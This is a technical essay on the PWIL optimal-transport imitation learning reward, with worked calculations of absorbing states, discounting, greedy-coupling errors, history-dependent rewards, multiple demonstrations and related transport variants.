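| Treatment of the ending | Copy the expert | Walk to 4 and wait there | Spend two steps at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.29 | 9 |
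| Extend only the demonstration | 5 | 6.21 | 3.88 |
| Extend the demonstration and the agent's episode | 10 | 6.21 | 4.88 |

Extending only the demonstration stops the agent from delaying along the way, but waiting in front of the door still earns more than opening it. An agent that opens the door leaves five of the six samples at position 5 unused and gets no reward for them, while one that waits at position 4 uses all six, each at a distance of 1. Opening the door earns the most only when the agent's episode continues as well.

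Dadashi and colleagues kept the expert in its final state until step 200 for their simulated door, which extends the demonstration but not the agent's episode. The training loop that Google Research released for PWIL computes one reward per step until the environment signals the end. With such a loop, the environment or the learning program has to supply the agent's remaining absorbing steps. An adversarial method has to learn the reward for those steps. In PWIL, the program could compute it by continuing to match the agent's final state to the leftover demonstration samples, since the number of remaining steps and the remaining mass are known.

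Survival bias helps in walking tasks where an episode ends when the body falls over, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a classifier fixed at 0.5 for every input, so every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. The agent scored around 1,000, about one third of the expert's score.

Orsini and colleagues found the same effect in a larger study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes end early when a robot falls or drops a pen. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on those five, but the advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. They conclude that much of the learning came from the reward's bias towards long episodes. These experiments used adversarial rewards, but the explanation depends only on the sign of the reward,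 so it should apply to PWIL too.

Survival alone can't account for PWIL's best result, though. Dadashi and colleagues report an average score above 7,000 on Humanoid with a single demonstration. They put the score for just standing at around 5,000, so an agent that scores 7,000 is running.

A good test would separate staying alive from imitating. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small diagnostic tasks built for this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep alternating in the first task and end the episode in the second. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second. PWIL without the absorbing steps should show this pattern unless β is large. If the expert leaves at once and T = 10, leaving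 earns a single reward of α, while staying earns ten smaller rewards. Staying earns more in total whenever those ten average more than α/10.

### Losses far in the future

The returns so far weight every step equally. Dadashi and colleagues trained their agents with a discount of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Discounting makes standing still look better, because its rewards come early, while the mass is still nearby, and its losses come late.

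For a long episode, the discounted return from standing at the first sample, as a share of the discounted maximum, is approximately

$$\frac{1 - \gamma}{1 - \gamma e^{-\beta g}}$$

where γ is the discount. With βg = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, standing still earns 10% of the maximum without discounting and 50% with it. With βg = 0.1 the share rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. The useful comparison is between βg and 1 − γ. If the reward falls by much less than 1% per step of standing, an agent with a discount of 0.99 has little reason to move.

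The effect is greatest when much of the mass is in one place. Suppose the expert spent the first 500 of 1,000 steps in a resting posture. An agent that rests for the whole episode earns full reward for the first 500 steps and, if the other samples are far away, almost nothing afterwards. It loses half of the undiscounted return but only 0.7% of the discounted return, measured from the start of the episode.

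The loss carries more weight as it gets closer. At step 450, with 50 steps of capacity left, the first step without a good match has a weight of about 0.6. An agent would then have a strong reason to start moving, but only if its observations showed how much capacity remained.

Dadashi and colleagues also used 5-step returns, so the network estimating future reward learns from five actual rewards at a time before relying on its own estimate. A loss then affects the estimates for earlier states sooner, but its weight stays the same. A higher discount would give the loss more weight. At 0.999, with βg = 0.01, an agent that stands still earns about 14% of the discounted maximum instead of 50%. However, higher discounts tend to make learning harder because each estimate depends on more of the future. In the experiments by Orsini and colleagues, the discount was among the most important settings,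 and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on every task. At 0.97, the agent that stands still would earn 76%.

### The right states in the wrong order

An agent can also earn the full return without completing the task, because the maximum depends only on which states it visits and how often. For example, if an expert walks from position 1 to position 3 to collect a parcel and brings it back, the recording is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. An agent that moves through 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 matches every recorded sample exactly and earns 5 out of 5, even though it waits at positions 1 and 2 and never brings the parcel back. Discounting doesn't change this, since every reward is already at its maximum.

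This example compares only positions. If the state also recorded whether the agent was carrying the parcel, the second visits to positions 2 and 1 would no longer match the first. Comparing actions would also help, because the expert never stood still on the way. When neither is available, the calculation has to account for order in another way. Zhu and colleagues list three options: changing what the coupling matches, for example from single states to short sequences, changing the distance, or restricting which steps can be matched with which samples.

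## Calculations: wrong early matches and a reward that depends on the past

The greedy coupling never revises a match, so a wrong early match can use up the sample that should go to a later, correct step. Suppose a demonstration has two samples, at positions 0 and 3, and the agent visits 1.6 and then 3. The first step is slightly closer to the sample at 3, so the greedy coupling uses up that sample. The second step lands exactly on 3, but only the sample at 0 has mass left.

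| Agent step | Greedy coupling | Reward | Optimal coupling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 1.6 | to 3, distance 1.4 | 0.25 | to 0, distance 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 2, at 3 | to 0, distance 3 | 0.05 | to 3, distance 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4.4 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.20 |

As before, α = β = 1, and the distances leave out the constant mass of 1/2. The perfect second step gets a reward of exp(−3), or about 0.05, instead of 1.

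The return also drops sharply when the first step crosses 1.5. If the first step is just below 1.5, the greedy coupling matches it to 0, and the two steps together earn about 1.22. If it is just above 1.5, they earn about 0.27, even though the optimal total distance hardly changes. Almost all of this 0.95 drop comes from the second step.

After the wrong match, the agent would also do better to go back. A second step at 0 would earn 1, for a return of 1.25. Under the optimal coupling, the two choices would be nearly tied, with going back earning 1.25 and going on earning 1.20. Under the greedy coupling, the agent has a much stronger incentive to move away from the goal.

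Dadashi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agent states and three expert states on a line, where greedy matching gives a total of 7, compared with 5 for the optimal matching.

### The worst case

This rule is the greedy algorithm for online minimum-cost matching. *The Power of Greedy for Online Minimum Cost Matching on the Line* (Balkanski, Faenza and Perivier, 2022) gives ride-hailing as an application. Free cars wait at known places, passengers' requests arrive one at a time, and the platform must immediately and permanently assign a car to each request while keeping the total distance low. The greedy algorithm always sends the nearest free car. In PWIL, the demonstration samples are the cars and the agent's steps are the requests. This correspondence is exact when T = D. If T is a multiple of D, each sample corresponds to T/D cars in the same place.

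The standard measure of such an algorithm is its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its total distance to the optimal total. For the greedy algorithm with n samples, this ratio is exactly $2^n - 1$, a result that Anthony and Chung (2013), in *Online Bottleneck Matching*, credit to Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs (1993), in *Online Weighted Matching*. With two samples the limit is 3, and the example above reaches 2.75. With three samples the limit is 7, and the illustration by Dadashi and colleagues has a ratio of 1.4.

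Anthony and Chung also reproduce a layout that causes this kind of failure. With five samples, the positions are about −1.01, 1, 3, 7 and 15. The agent visits 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so only its first step misses a sample.

| Agent step | Sample chosen by the greedy coupling | Distance | Distance to the sample it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
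| 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | −1.01 | 16.01 | 0 |

Greedy matching gives each step the sample that the next step needs, so the last step is left with the sample at the start. The greedy total is 31.01, and the optimal total is 1.01. With α = β = 1, the agent earns 0.52 instead of the 4.36 it would earn under the optimal coupling, because nearly every step loses most of its possible reward.

An online rule called Permutation, proposed by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs, does better. At each step, it computes the matching with the smallest total distance for all the agent's steps so far, finds the one sample that this matching uses and the previous one didn't, and matches the new step to that sample. In the five-sample example, Permutation also matches the first step to 1, but it then matches the second step to −1.01 and the other three exactly. The total distance is 3.01 and the return is 3.50.

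Permutation's ratio is 2n − 1, which for 50 samples is 99 rather than about $10^{15}$. *On-line algorithms for weighted bipartite matching and stable marriages* (Khuller, Mitchell and Vazirani, 1994) studies a similar algorithm. The abstract of its 1991 conference version gives the same ratio and states that no deterministic online algorithm can guarantee a better one in every metric space. Some of the error therefore comes from having to choose matches before the episode ends, whatever the rule. In the two-sample example, Permutation makes the same mistake as the greedy coupling.

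Spare capacity would also help. Anthony and Chung report that the ratio falls from exponential to logarithmic in n if the greedy algorithm can use each sample twice while the optimal matching can use it only once. PWIL has no spare capacity because the agent and the demonstration have equal mass. Adding some would weaken the protection against revisiting. If each sample in the five-position corridor could be matched to two steps, an agent could earn the full return of 5 by moving through positions 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Standing at position 1 would earn 2.87 instead of 1.57.

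### Why typical episodes may be much milder

The bad layout needs each gap to be twice the one before it. With 50 samples, the largest gap would be about $10^{14}$ times the smallest, and no robot's joint angles vary over such a wide range of scales.

An agent that stays close enough to the demonstration never causes a wrong match. Suppose T = D and each agent step's distance from its own sample is less than half the smallest gap between samples. Each step's own sample is then the nearest one, and no other step has taken it, so the greedy and optimal couplings are the same. In the first example, the error is 1.6, just over half the gap of 3.

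Slightly larger errors can cause a wrong match at every step but reduce the total reward only modestly. Suppose five samples lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the agent runs just over half a position ahead throughout. The greedy coupling matches each of the first four steps to the next sample along, and the last step to the only sample left, at 1. The total distance is about 6.5, compared with an optimal 2.5, and the agent earns a reward of 2.44 instead of 3.03. The whole loss falls on the last step, which is a problem if the agent finishes the task there.

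Keeping only some of the demonstration's steps can produce a similar loss even if the agent makes no errors. Suppose an expert moves steadily along a line for 1,000 steps, and the demonstration keeps steps 1, 21, 41, ..., 981. An agent that copies the expert perfectly spends only about 10 steps nearest to the first sample, which has room for 20, and about 30 steps nearest to the last. The greedy coupling must therefore match the agent's last nine or ten steps to the room left in the first sample. This loss is a small part of the return, and a running body would usually have samples with room left closer by, because its postures repeat.

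Balkanski and colleagues wanted to explain why the greedy algorithm does well in practice despite its terrible worst case. They cite experiments on real spatial data in which it beat other algorithms in most tests. Their own results are for points on a line:

| Positions of the samples | Positions of the agent's steps | Greedy algorithm's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst case | $2^n - 1$ |
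| Worst case | Worst case, but in random order | between about $n^{0.22}$ and n |
| Worst case | Random | proportional to log n |
| Random | Random | at most a constant |

The second row comes from earlier work that they cite, and all rows but the first omit constant factors. One greedy match can change which samples are free much later and far away, which they call a "butterfly effect". With enough randomness, these effects stay small on average.

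These theorems don't cover PWIL directly because they assume random points, each independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere on the line. An agent's successive states are close together, and its errors tend to persist, so an agent that is ahead at one step is usually still ahead at the next, as in the example of running half a position ahead. A learning agent also changes its behaviour in response to the reward. Dadashi and colleagues obtained better evidence by measuring the gap on trained agents, and they called their greedy bound "empirically tight".

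### The same state with different rewards

The two-sample example has a second problem, which is that the reward depends on the states the agent visited earlier. An agent that reaches position 3 after visiting 1.4 earns 1 there, while one that reaches it after visiting 1.6 earns 0.05, even if both take the same action. The rewards differ because the remaining mass differs. The agent can't see that mass, since it observes only its state, its action, the reward and the next state. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is "history dependent".

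Most agents train one network, often called the critic, to estimate how much future reward will follow from a state and action, and a second network, the policy, to choose actions with high estimates. A critic whose input is only the state and action must give both histories the same estimate. If half of the recorded visits to position 3 earned 1 and half earned 0.05, its best prediction of the immediate reward is about 0.52, which is far too low after one history and far too high after the other.

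The same happens to an agent that stands at position 1 in the corridor. Its five rewards there are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, and they average 0.31. The capacity limit makes the fifth step there almost worthless, but an agent that sees only its position can't tell the fifth step from the first. It can learn that staying is poor on average, but not when staying stops being worthwhile. (The demonstration pairs already in the agent's store also ignore the history.)

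In many tasks, the agent can still infer enough of the history from its current state. An agent that walks the corridor without stopping has used the samples at 1, 2 and 3 by the time it reaches position 4, so knowing its position is almost enough to know the remaining mass. A body running at a steady pace uses up the samples from each part of its stride at about the same rate, so good matches remain available until near the end. This may be why Dadashi and colleagues got good results from policies without memory. The hidden mass matters most when the agent pauses, goes back or recovers from a mistake, which are the cases the capacity limit is meant to handle.

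### When a policy needs memory

Suppose an expert waits at a charger for two steps and then works at a bench for two. Each correct match earns 1, and a wrong match earns nothing because the two places are so far apart. The agent starts at the charger, observes only its current location, and can't return to the charger once it has left.

A policy without memory has to leave the charger with the same probability at every step. If it always leaves at once, it earns 3 out of 4, and if it never leaves, it earns 2. If it stays with probability q, its expected return is

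$$3 + q - q^2 - q^3$$

This peaks at about 3.19, when q = 1/3. With that q, the agent spends exactly two steps at the charger in only 22% of episodes. An agent that could count its steps there would leave after two and earn 4 every time.

This is a small case of a more general result. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied objectives that depend on how an agent divides its time between states. Let d be the share of its steps that the agent spends in each state during one episode, and let F measure how far d is from the expert's shares. There are two ways to score a policy:

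$$F\big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[F(d)\big]$$

The left-hand score averages the shares over many episodes and then compares the average with the expert, while the right-hand score compares each episode with the expert and then averages the results. The two are equal for an ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state, but usually not for imitation. If an agent spends half of its episodes entirely at the charger and the other half entirely at the bench, its average shares match the expert's exactly, but none of its episodes resembles the expert's.

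Mutti and colleagues note that researchers usually analyse the average over infinitely many episodes but run only a few in practice. They prove that the loss from optimising that average instead of the score for n pooled episodes is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the guarantee is weakest for a single episode. PWIL always scores each episode separately. Its return depends on the order of the steps as well as on d, because its coupling is greedy, but the charger example shows that the agent can still need memory.

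In a small imitation experiment, Mutti and colleagues used episodes of 12 steps and an expert that spent one third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. The best policy with memory matched these shares exactly in every episode, while the policy that was best on average sometimes missed them.

A clock would be enough in the charger example, where the agent only needs to leave after the second step, but it isn't enough when chance affects the episode. Suppose an expert demonstrates inspecting two rooms off a hallway, in the order hallway, left room, hallway, right room. A faulty door sends the agent into a random room the first time it leaves the hallway. When the agent returns, the clock shows the same time whichever room it visited, but it should choose the room it hasn't seen. With only a clock, it chooses correctly half the time and earns 3.5 out of 4 on average.

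Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that in some problems the best policy with a clock beats every policy without one, and that in some problems the best policy with a full history beats every policy with only a clock. They work with endless episodes in which later steps count for less. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) had already found that the number of episodes scored also matters when episodes are endless, contrary to an earlier suggestion by Mutti and colleagues.

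### Showing the agent the remaining mass

One way to remove the hidden information is to add the remaining mass to the agent's observations. In PWIL this takes D numbers, one for each demonstration sample. Together with the state and action, these numbers determine the greedy reward. The agent can also work out the current time step from their sum, which falls by 1/T at every step.

Santos and colleagues prove a similar result. They add a running count of how often the agent has been in each state and taken each action, with later visits weighted less, and show that a deterministic policy can be optimal using only the current state and this count.

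Including the remaining mass would make the observation much larger. In the older version of Humanoid that Dadashi and colleagues used, it would grow from 376 numbers to 426 with one subsampled demonstration, 576 with four and 926 with eleven. The number of possible situations grows much faster. With 50 samples that are each either used or unused, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. Most of them will never occur, but the agent can't meet the same combination twice in an episode, since the mass only goes down. It has to generalise from similar combinations.

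Santos and colleagues show that finding the best policy for a single episode is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They prove this by turning a number puzzle into a task for an agent. At each step, the agent decides whether to include the next number from a list, and it gets a perfect score only if the included numbers add up to a target. Imitating one demonstration may be far easier than solving this task.

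They avoid solving the whole problem by planning as the episode goes along. At each step, their program simulates 4,000 possible continuations from the current state and count, then picks the most promising action. They compared it with the policy that is best on average over infinitely many episodes. The imitation scores are squared differences from the expert's shares, so lower is better:

| Imitation task | Random policy | Best policy on average | Planning with the running count |
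|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mountain car, on a 10 × 10 grid | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Memory helped in three of the four tasks, though each figure comes from only ten runs. The method also needs a simulator and a state space small enough for counting visits, so in its current form it would not work for Humanoid. Santos and colleagues suggest compressing the count in future work.

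PWIL has simpler partial solutions. A clock adds one number and would solve the charger example. The average position of the remaining samples adds as many numbers as the state has, and would show the agent roughly where the unused mass is. A policy with its own learned memory could work out the remaining mass from its past states, though it is harder to train. Giving the remaining mass to the critic alone would stop the critic from averaging over histories, and the finished policy wouldn't need the demonstrations when used, but the policy still couldn't choose to leave the charger after exactly two steps.

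### Rewards that change during training

One reply is that adversarial imitation also has a changing reward and often works. Dadashi and colleagues make this comparison when they call their cost "non-stationary, similarly to adversarial IL methods".

However, an adversarial reward changes only when the classifier does. If the classifier stopped learning, the reward would depend only on the agent's current state and action, so the agent would face an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A program can also recompute the rewards for old steps with the latest classifier, so the critic doesn't have to learn from outdated rewards.

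In PWIL, the reward for a state can change from one step to the next, and this happens in every episode, however long training continues. Collecting more data only makes the critic's average over histories more accurate. Recomputing old rewards wouldn't help either, because they were correct for their histories. The problem shrinks if the agent becomes more consistent, because it then tends to reach each state with about the same mass remaining.

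Adversarial methods have a different weakness. The classifier usually learns from steps pooled over many episodes, so it discourages loitering only if the agent loiters too much on average. In the charger example, a policy that stays with probability 0.54 spends two steps there on average, the same as the expert. A classifier trained only on pooled positions could not distinguish this policy from the expert, yet only about a quarter of the episodes would divide their time as the expert did. PWIL's reward reflects the difference, giving this policy an expected return of 3.09 out of 4, but an agent that observes only its position can achieve at most 3.19.

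## Calculations: few demonstrations and branching tasks

Pooling several demonstrations can bring back a problem that the capacity limit solves for a single one. Dadashi and colleagues merge the demonstrations into one unordered set, which a full episode has to use up. If two demonstrations take different routes, an agent that follows one perfectly still has to assign half its mass to samples from the other.

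Suppose one demonstration visits positions L1, L2, L3 and L4 on the left branch of a fork, and another visits R1 to R4 on the right branch. Neighbouring positions on a branch are 1 apart, and the two branches run side by side, 10 apart. An episode has T = 4 steps and the pool has D = 8 samples, so each step has to fill two samples. The reward is exp(−mean distance to those two samples). An agent that follows the left demonstration perfectly gets these rewards:

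| Agent step | Samples it fills | Mean distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L1 and L2 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| L2 | L3 and L4 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| L3 | two on the right branch | about 10 | almost 0 |
| L4 | the last two on the right branch | about 10 | almost 0 |

The return is 0.83. If the program compared the same episode with the left demonstration alone, the return would be 4.

The agent also has no incentive to finish. If it walks to L2 and stops, its return is within 0.0001 of 0.83, because every position on the left branch is about 10 away from the samples that remain for its last two steps.

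With K equally common branches, each step fills K samples, so the agent uses up the samples on its own branch after about 1/K of the steps it should spend there. The parts of a task that all the demonstrations share don't have this problem. Suppose both demonstrations share a trunk of four positions and then split. The agent earns 4 on the trunk, because each step fills both copies of its own position at zero distance, and then 0.83 on the branch, for a total of 4.83 out of 8.

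The reward also depends on how far apart the branches are. If they are less than 1 apart, each step fills its own sample and the one directly across from it. At a separation of 0.5, the left run earns 3.12 out of 4. The loss becomes severe when the other branch is much farther away than the next few positions on the agent's own branch.

### Right on average, wrong in every episode

A policy that takes the left branch in one episode and the right branch in the next matches the pooled distribution exactly over the two episodes. It still earns 0.83 in each episode because PWIL scores each one separately, as in the charger example.

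The highest possible return in this fork is 2.43. Any two samples are at least 1 apart, so a step's mean distance from them is at least 0.5 and its reward is at most 0.61. An agent that visits L1, L3, R1 and R3 reaches this maximum return. Visiting L2, L3, R2 and R3 also earns 2.43 if the step at L2 fills L1 rather than L3, which is equally near, and the step at R2 likewise fills R1 rather than R3. If those steps fill L3 and R3 instead, the return is 1.66. The published algorithm has no rule for ties. Most agents couldn't jump 10 units in one step, but one that could would earn almost three times as much for a route that neither demonstration took.

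The optimal coupling doesn't help, because it matches half of each step of a perfect left run to the agent's own position and half to the position across from it. Every step then has a mean distance of 5, and the return is only 0.03. A path halfway between the branches also has a mean distance of 5 at every step, so its Wasserstein distance to the pool is the same as the left run's. The greedy coupling does slightly better, with a return of 0.83 for the left run and 0.03 for the halfway path, because it gives the good matches to the early steps.

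### Matching an episode to its best demonstration

The most direct remedy is to avoid pooling the demonstrations. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, compute the optimal coupling between a recorded episode and each demonstration separately, then keep the rewards from the demonstration that gives the highest return. Under this rule, the left run on the fork earns 4, standing at L1 earns 1.55, and the route through L1, L3, R1 and R3 earns 2.

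Luo and colleagues label recorded episodes before training starts, so they can wait for the best match. PWIL has to pay the agent during the episode, before it knows which branch the agent will take. A program could keep a separate copy of the remaining mass for each demonstration k, add up a running return $R_k$ for each, and pay only the increase in the best one:

$$r_t = \max_k R_k(t) - \max_k R_k(t-1)$$

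These rewards are never negative, and without discounting they add up to the return from the best demonstration. An agent that visits L1, L2, R3 and R4 earns 1, 1, 0 and 0, because its last two steps only raise the right-hand total to match the left-hand one. However, the reward now depends on more hidden information, because it requires the remaining mass and the running return for every demonstration.

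This remedy also gives an agent that always goes left as much reward as one that uses both branches, so training can drop the harder branch. That is fine if the branches are two ways of doing the same job. But if the expert went left because a parcel was there, and the state doesn't record where the parcel is, an agent can earn full reward on the wrong branch. And if the best solution begins like one demonstration and ends like another, the agent gets credit for only part of it.

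### Averaging the demonstrations

In *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Sebag, Cohen and Deisenroth (2023) criticise a common variant of pooling that joins the demonstrations and then keeps a subsample the same length as one demonstration. If the subsample from the fork is L1, L3, R1 and R3, the left run earns 1.37 out of 4, so subsampling doesn't solve the problem.

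Their alternative compares the agent with all the demonstrations jointly. In theory, this is equivalent to comparing it with a barycentre, a geometric average that minimises the total squared transport distance to the demonstrations. (They use an approximation based on one-dimensional projections, which gives the same average on this fork.)

Averaging the two branches gives a target path halfway between them, 5 units from each. If the branches pass on opposite sides of a tree, the target path runs through the tree. Following the target path earns the full reward of 4, while following either demonstrated route earns 0.03.

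Averaging makes more sense when the demonstrations are variations on one movement. If two demonstrations run 0.4 apart, their average is only 0.2 from each, and an agent that follows either demonstration earns 3.27. Sebag and colleagues used experts of this kind. In one task the experts swung pendulums of different lengths or masses, and in the other they balanced a pole on a cart, with different pole lengths or cart masses.

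Squaring the distances also matters. With unsquared distances, as in PWIL, the halfway path's transport distances to the two demonstrations total 5 + 5 = 10, and the left demonstration's total 0 + 10 = 10. Both are therefore barycentres, as is every parallel path between the branches.

### Leaving some mass unmatched

Another approach keeps the pool but lets the agent ignore part of it. In Zhu and colleagues' definition of partial transport, the coupling moves only a chosen share m of the mass and leaves the rest unmatched on both sides. No sample can receive more than its usual capacity.

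With m = 1/2, this works well on the fork. Half of each left step's mass goes to that step's own sample, so the transport cost is 0 and the right branch no longer matters. If an agent stops at L2, mass has to move from there to fill L3 and L4, which raises the transport cost to 0.375, so the capacity limit still discourages stopping.

But the right value of m depends on the task. With the shared trunk, a complete left run can match three quarters of the pool exactly: all of the trunk, which is half of the mass, and half of the rest. If m is still 1/2, the trunk alone is enough, so an agent can walk to the fork and stop there at no cost. For K equally common branches and a shared portion s, the largest share that a perfect run can match exactly is

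$$m = s + \frac{1-s}{K}$$

Someone would have to know how much the demonstrations overlap before choosing m.

A simpler version for PWIL would increase every sample's capacity and let the agent finish with some of it unused. If the capacity is doubled on the fork, each step fills one whole sample, so the left run earns 4. In the version with a trunk, each trunk position has two samples, and each can now absorb a full step. An agent can then stay for two steps at each of the four trunk positions and earn the full 8 without reaching the fork. Wherever the demonstrations overlap, the agent can again revisit states without losing reward.

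Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed limit with a penalty. *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) describes its own use of the idea as a relaxation of matching the expert's distribution. One form makes the agent place all of its mass but lets the mass received by each sample, $q_j$, differ from 1/D:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i,j} d(s_i, s^e_j)\,\theta[i,j] \;+\; \lambda \sum_j q_j \ln (D\,q_j)$$

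A large λ makes the limit almost strict, and a small λ makes it weak. Applied to finished episodes on the original fork, the formula gives these costs (lower is better):

| λ | Follow the left branch | Visit L1, L3, R1, R3 | Stand at L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5 | 0.5 | 5.84 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 0.49 | 4.88 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With λ = 1, the left run has a much lower cost than standing still, but crossing between branches still has the lowest cost. With λ = 0.1, crossing no longer has an advantage, but the cost of standing still is only 0.14 higher than that of doing the task. As λ approaches 0, each step is matched to its nearest sample, which gives the support reward. On this fork, no value of λ both removes the advantage of crossing and strongly discourages standing still.

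### Starts and goals that no demonstration covers

Too few demonstrations cause different problems, even when the task has only one route. Suppose each episode begins at one of ten equally likely positions. The chance that no demonstration began at the agent's starting position is 90% with one demonstration, 66% with four and 31% with eleven.

In the five-position corridor, suppose the recording runs from 1 to 5 but the agent starts at 3. If it walks to 5 and waits there, it earns 3.07, because its last two steps must be matched to the samples at 1 and 2. It earns 3.27 if it walks to 5 and back to 3, and the same if it walks to 1 and back to 3 without ever approaching the goal. A support reward would give 5 in all three cases, so the capacity limit here penalizes the agent for skipping a stretch it had no need to walk.

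Zhu and colleagues describe a method that finds the demonstration sample closest to the agent's start and counts only the transport costs to that sample and later ones. The agent is then not penalized for skipping the earlier samples, but any step that the coupling matches to them also goes unpenalized, so the agent can take idle steps without penalty.

A new goal causes a similar problem. If the goal is now at 3, walking there and stopping earns 3.50, while walking past it to 5 earns the full 5. Adding the goal's position to the state helps only if some demonstration had a similar goal.

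Unseen states are harder still for a learner that copies actions without practising. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied tasks with n states, N demonstrations and T steps per episode. They show that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, copying the expert loses at most an amount proportional to $nT^2/N$ in expected task reward. No method without knowledge of the environment's transitions can do better in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do during N practice episodes. The factor T² arises because one mistake in an unfamiliar state can spoil the rest of the episode.

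PWIL is better placed, since its agent practises and gets more reward as it gets closer to the demonstrations. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. The expert's usual action leads to a random state, and a few of these states never appear in the demonstrations. A learner that only copies has no guidance in those missing states, while one that matches distributions takes the expert's action because it may lead back to a demonstrated state.

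### A faster or slower learner

A single demonstration also sets a pace for the task. *See to Touch* (2023) trains a robot hand with rewards from an optimal coupling. It notes that a robot that repeats the first observation and then stays one step behind the expert is penalised only lightly, because the coupling finds good matches among neighbouring observations.

A one-step delay reduces the PWIL reward less when the demonstration is recorded at finer spacing. In the corridor, an agent that visits 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is matched to the samples at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so four of its five steps have a distance of 1. Its total reward is 2.47 out of 5. If the positions were 0.1 apart, the total would be 4.62.

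A persistent difference in speed lowers the return more. An agent that moves at half the expert's pace, through 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, earns 2.01 even though it never goes the wrong way. An agent that moves at double the pace, through 1, 3 and 5, and then waits at 5 earns 3.42. It could raise its return to 5 by slowing down to the expert's speed. Rewarding it for slowing down is sensible if the timing is part of the skill, but not if the expert was slow because a person was steering the robot with a joystick.

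Rules that match steps by time can't handle a persistent difference in speed either. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that lets agent step i match expert step j only if i and j differ by no more than a fixed number of steps. An agent moving at half the expert's speed falls one step further behind every two steps, so it exceeds a limit of 10 after 20 steps.

### Fitting accidental frequencies

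A small set of demonstrations can also give the wrong frequencies for states it does cover. If the environment sends the expert to either of two states with equal probability, 100 demonstrations will rarely split exactly 50 to 50. Swamy and colleagues prove that trying to match a chance imbalance like this can make a learner abandon an action it has seen the expert take.

Their example has two states and N demonstrations. An episode begins in state 2 with probability $1/\sqrt{N}$ and otherwise in state 1. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the agent then stays in that state until the episode ends. In state 2, the learner can instead take an action that always keeps it there. The true reward, which the learner does not observe, is 1 for each step in state 1 after the first action.

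The learner compares each policy's state-action frequencies with those of the demonstrations at each time step and chooses the policy with the smallest sum of absolute differences. Suppose N = 100, so 10% of episodes begin in state 2, and 55 of the 100 demonstrations happen to end up there. If the learner copies the expert, it ends up in state 2 only 50% of the time. If it always takes the other action when it starts in state 2, it ends up there 55% of the time, which matches the data exactly.

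This creates a mismatch at the first step, because the demonstrations contain the expert's action. But the better match applies to every later step. Changing the probability of the expert's action affects the first-step mismatch at a rate of at most $2/\sqrt{N}$ and the later mismatch at a rate of $(T-1)/\sqrt{N}$. For episodes of four steps or more, the later steps win, and the learner abandons the expert's action completely. It then loses about

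$$\frac{T}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

in task reward, or 50 out of the expert's 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps. A learner that simply copied the expert would lose nothing in this task once it had seen the expert act in both states.

Swamy and colleagues state the result "with constant probability", but the constant in their proof is tiny. They assume that the share of demonstrations in state 2 exceeds one half by at least $2/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 demonstrations, that means at least 70 in state 2, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. Their algebra also holds with a quarter of that excess, or at least 55 demonstrations, which happens about 18% of the time. With an even smaller excess, the learner still takes the other action in some episodes.

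They address this by replaying the expert's observed actions in a simulator. In the example, 10,000 replays would bring the estimated share close to one half, with a typical error of half a percentage point. In general, the method uses replays for the parts of an episode where the expert's action is known with confidence, and the original demonstrations elsewhere. The worst-case loss grows as the smaller of $T^{3/2}/N$ and $T/\sqrt{N}$, up to factors for the number of states and logarithms. An earlier method by Rajaraman and colleagues achieves the same rate by copying the expert in every state the demonstrations cover and matching distributions only in the others. Both methods need recorded actions and a model of the environment, so neither works with video alone.

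### What carries over to PWIL

The theorem doesn't apply directly to PWIL. It concerns a learner that compares frequencies at each time step, averages them over many episodes, and treats any two different states as equally different. PWIL merges all the time steps, scores one episode at a time, and uses distances. The theorem's assumptions about the task, a consistent expert and random transitions, can hold for either method.

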